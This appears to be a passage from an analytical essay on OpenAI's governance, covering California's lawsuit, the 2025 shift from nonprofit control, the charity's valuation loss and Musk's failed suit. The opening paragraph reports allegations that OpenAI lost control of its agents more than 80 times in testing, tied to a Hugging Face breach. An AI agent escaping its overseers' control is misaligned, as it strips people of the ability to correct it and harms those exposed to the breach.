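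California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, two days before the paper appeared. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. He argues that the breach was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Leike had said much the same about products two years earlier. Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it give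 up profits from them. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation.

No court has yet tested these allegations. Like Vaughan's argument, they rely on what OpenAI knew, and Bonta cites as evidence the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Using the warnings this way gives other companies a reason to say less about danger, as some critics of attacks on OpenAI had feared. But California accepts that companies can build advanced AI if they do it safely, and its case is mainly about hacking and deception.

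OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for disclosing incidents. It also said that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't answer Vaughan's wider charge, and in making it OpenAI concedes that the labs know about the problem.

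## The move away from nonprofit control

No accessible post by Vaughan discusses OpenAI's change of corporate structure, so how the change bears on the 2022 argument is a matter of interpretation. Under the old structure, OpenAI could answer critics who called it reckless by pointing out that a charity could order the company to stop and that a cap on returns limited what investors could gain if it continued. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had removed the cap and narrowed the charity's control.

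### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 deal

The plan that OpenAI published on 27 December 2024 would have almost ended the charity's control. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation in which the charity would hold shares. The company would run its own operations, while the charity would hire staff to work on causes such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose supporters included former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates, objected that these causes had no explicit connection to AI safety. The charity's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

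Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had opened a review that October, when news of the plan came out. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, and under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also reviewed the plan. According to Fortune (2025), former employees and other charities petitioned both to block it.

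In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation, which has no limit on what investors can earn, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted. OpenAI had already raised tens of billions of dollars on condition that it restructured, and a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required it to do so by the end of 2025. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* predicted that investors would let the charity keep control in return for an end to the caps on their profits, which is roughly what happened.

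OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, got about 27 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

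The deal also lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that count as AGI. Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not have covered AGI, which the charity alone was to govern. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the 2024 plan, discussed this in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the deal. He found it hard to see how the charity could ensure that AGI was safe while licensing it to a company it didn't control.

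### What the charity can still do

The charity's board no longer manages the company directly. It relies mainly on its right to choose the company's directors and on its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of its own members.

| | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing company directors | The charity controlled the company directly | The charity alone appoints them |
| Removing company directors | The charity | The charity, or two-thirds of the investors |
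| Stopping a model's release | The charity's board | The charity's safety committee |
| Duty of those in charge | The mission came before profit | Only the mission counts on safety and security; profit can count elsewhere |
| Charity's financial share | Profits above the investors' caps | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI grows enough |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No |

Investors can now remove the company's directors, although the charity would choose the replacements. In November 2023, they could only put pressure on the board that had dismissed Altman. The charity cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the company's board. That may make little difference while the two boards are nearly identical. According to Inside Philanthropy, all but one of the charity's directors also had a vote on the company's board. The overlap makes it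 easier for them to act, but it also means that most of them are supervising themselves.

Formally, the safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the charity's board but can attend the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. Whitmer thought the committee could arguably decide for itself what counted as a safety issue. But he worried that its four members were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and that a decision to block a major model could cost investors billions.

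Vaughan objected to building AGI, and the agreements with both states are less reassuring on that point because they mention halting releases but not training. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, guessed that the power to halt releases also extended to training, and the committee does oversee how OpenAI develops its models. A power over releases alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

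The company's directors cannot consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions, but they can on everything else. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a warning about this from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group expected OpenAI to treat many decisions as ordinary business, including when to release models and how to divide up computing power. The concern is plausible, since the division of computing power was at the centre of the Superalignment team's complaints.

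The attorneys general obtained several other conditions, most of which appear in the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- Most of the company's directors must be independent.
- Senior company staff must meet California's officials every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.
- The company must publish OpenAI's charter, including the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI.
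- The charity must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

The last condition exists because the charity's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board is free to give up. California would have three weeks to object or go to court, but the memorandum gives it no explicit veto. Mowshowitz doubted that Delaware would carry out its threat to sue. Bonta sued OpenAI a year later over the Hugging Face breach, so the threat of legal action now looks more credible.

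Delaware also gave the charity a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Whitmer saw the choice of the second as a test of whether OpenAI was serious. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research nonprofit in the same field. Christiano joined the safety committee and observes the company's board without a vote. Few people seem better qualified to challenge OpenAI on safety. But Christiano also advises the US government centre that tests AI models, and must now stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work involving OpenAI.

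### Whether the charity got a fair price

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough money. Altman said OpenAI would probably have to go public to pay for more powerful models, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and the new structure allows this. The argument has some historical support. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* recounts that DeepMind also started with high ideals about safety but ran short of money and sold itself to Google. OpenAI also pointed to the foundation's wealth and said it would start by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

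Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in history. He put the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for over $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. Under the old terms, the charity was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps, and he cited the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that these caps totaled about $272 billion.

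Suppose OpenAI turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the value at which it was reportedly hoping to go public. On Levine's figure, the charity's old claim would be worth about $728 billion, while its new 26 per cent stake would be worth $260 billion, a loss of $468 billion. At $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation at the time of the deal, the loss would be $98 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth less than about $368 billion, the charity would do better under the new terms.

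Mowshowitz's lower figure is well above $98 billion because he sees OpenAI as a bet on extreme success, and the old terms favoured the charity most in that case. In a simplified example, OpenAI has an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, so its average value is $500 billion. The charity's old claim would be worth $728 billion if OpenAI succeeded, or $364 billion on average, while its new stake would be worth $130 billion on average. The difference of $234 billion is close to his lower estimate.

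These numbers are rough. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and investors had put in more money since then. Higher caps would shrink the charity's old claim and so reduce the loss. Mowshowitz also corrected the post, because he had first assumed that the $500 billion valuation left out the charity's share.

The largest unknown is the warrant, which gives the charity a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the charity would receive. Whitmer thought the warrant might nearly replace the caps or might be a "fig leaf". He was somewhat reassured that Delaware had hired its own financial advisers. Even so, the charity very probably gave up most of its claim to the returns from an extreme success, which the caps had been designed to secure.

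A reader commenting on a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter made the best case for the deal, arguing that investors would never have properly funded a company with the old structure, so a quarter of a normal OpenAI was worth more than most of a crippled one. Mowshowitz had already argued in the post that OpenAI could have sold new uncapped shares while keeping the caps on earlier investments. He also thought it absurd that investors would ask for refunds after buying in at under $200 billion and seeing the valuation reach $500 billion. His argument seems right about the refunds but less convincing about Microsoft. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists Microsoft among the parties that could block the restructuring, and it had every reason to ask for something in return. Whitmer hadn't seen OpenAI struggle to raise money under the old terms, but said he lacked the information to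 judge.

Mowshowitz was much happier about control than about money. He thought the safety provisions were about as good as anyone could expect, and that if they lasted, they would matter more than the charity's share of the profits. He feared that a charity that had given up its financial rights would lose its other rights too. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, but it lasted only four days.

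Whitmer considered the result clearly better than the December 2024 plan. He thought one could reasonably argue that it even improved on the situation just before that plan, because two attorneys general were now watching. But he called it "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015. This harsher judgement is more telling because Whitmer had spent a year lobbying the attorneys general and had some reason to present the outcome as a success.

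The comparison with the founding matters most for Vaughan's argument because OpenAI's leaders had explained why they wanted a cap. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Without a cap, investors can profit from every further advance, so they keep a reason to favor haste that they would have lost on reaching the cap. This adds financial pressure to hurry, though it does not make AGI itself more dangerous. OpenAI can no longer claim to have limited that pressure, but it can still point to its safety committee when critics call it reckless.

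### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict was advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* reported.

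The jurors answered only the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose or whether Microsoft had helped them. Nor did they consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company. OpenAI won, but the verdict doesn't show that it kept its promises or that the charity got a fair price in 2025. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested it would be difficult.
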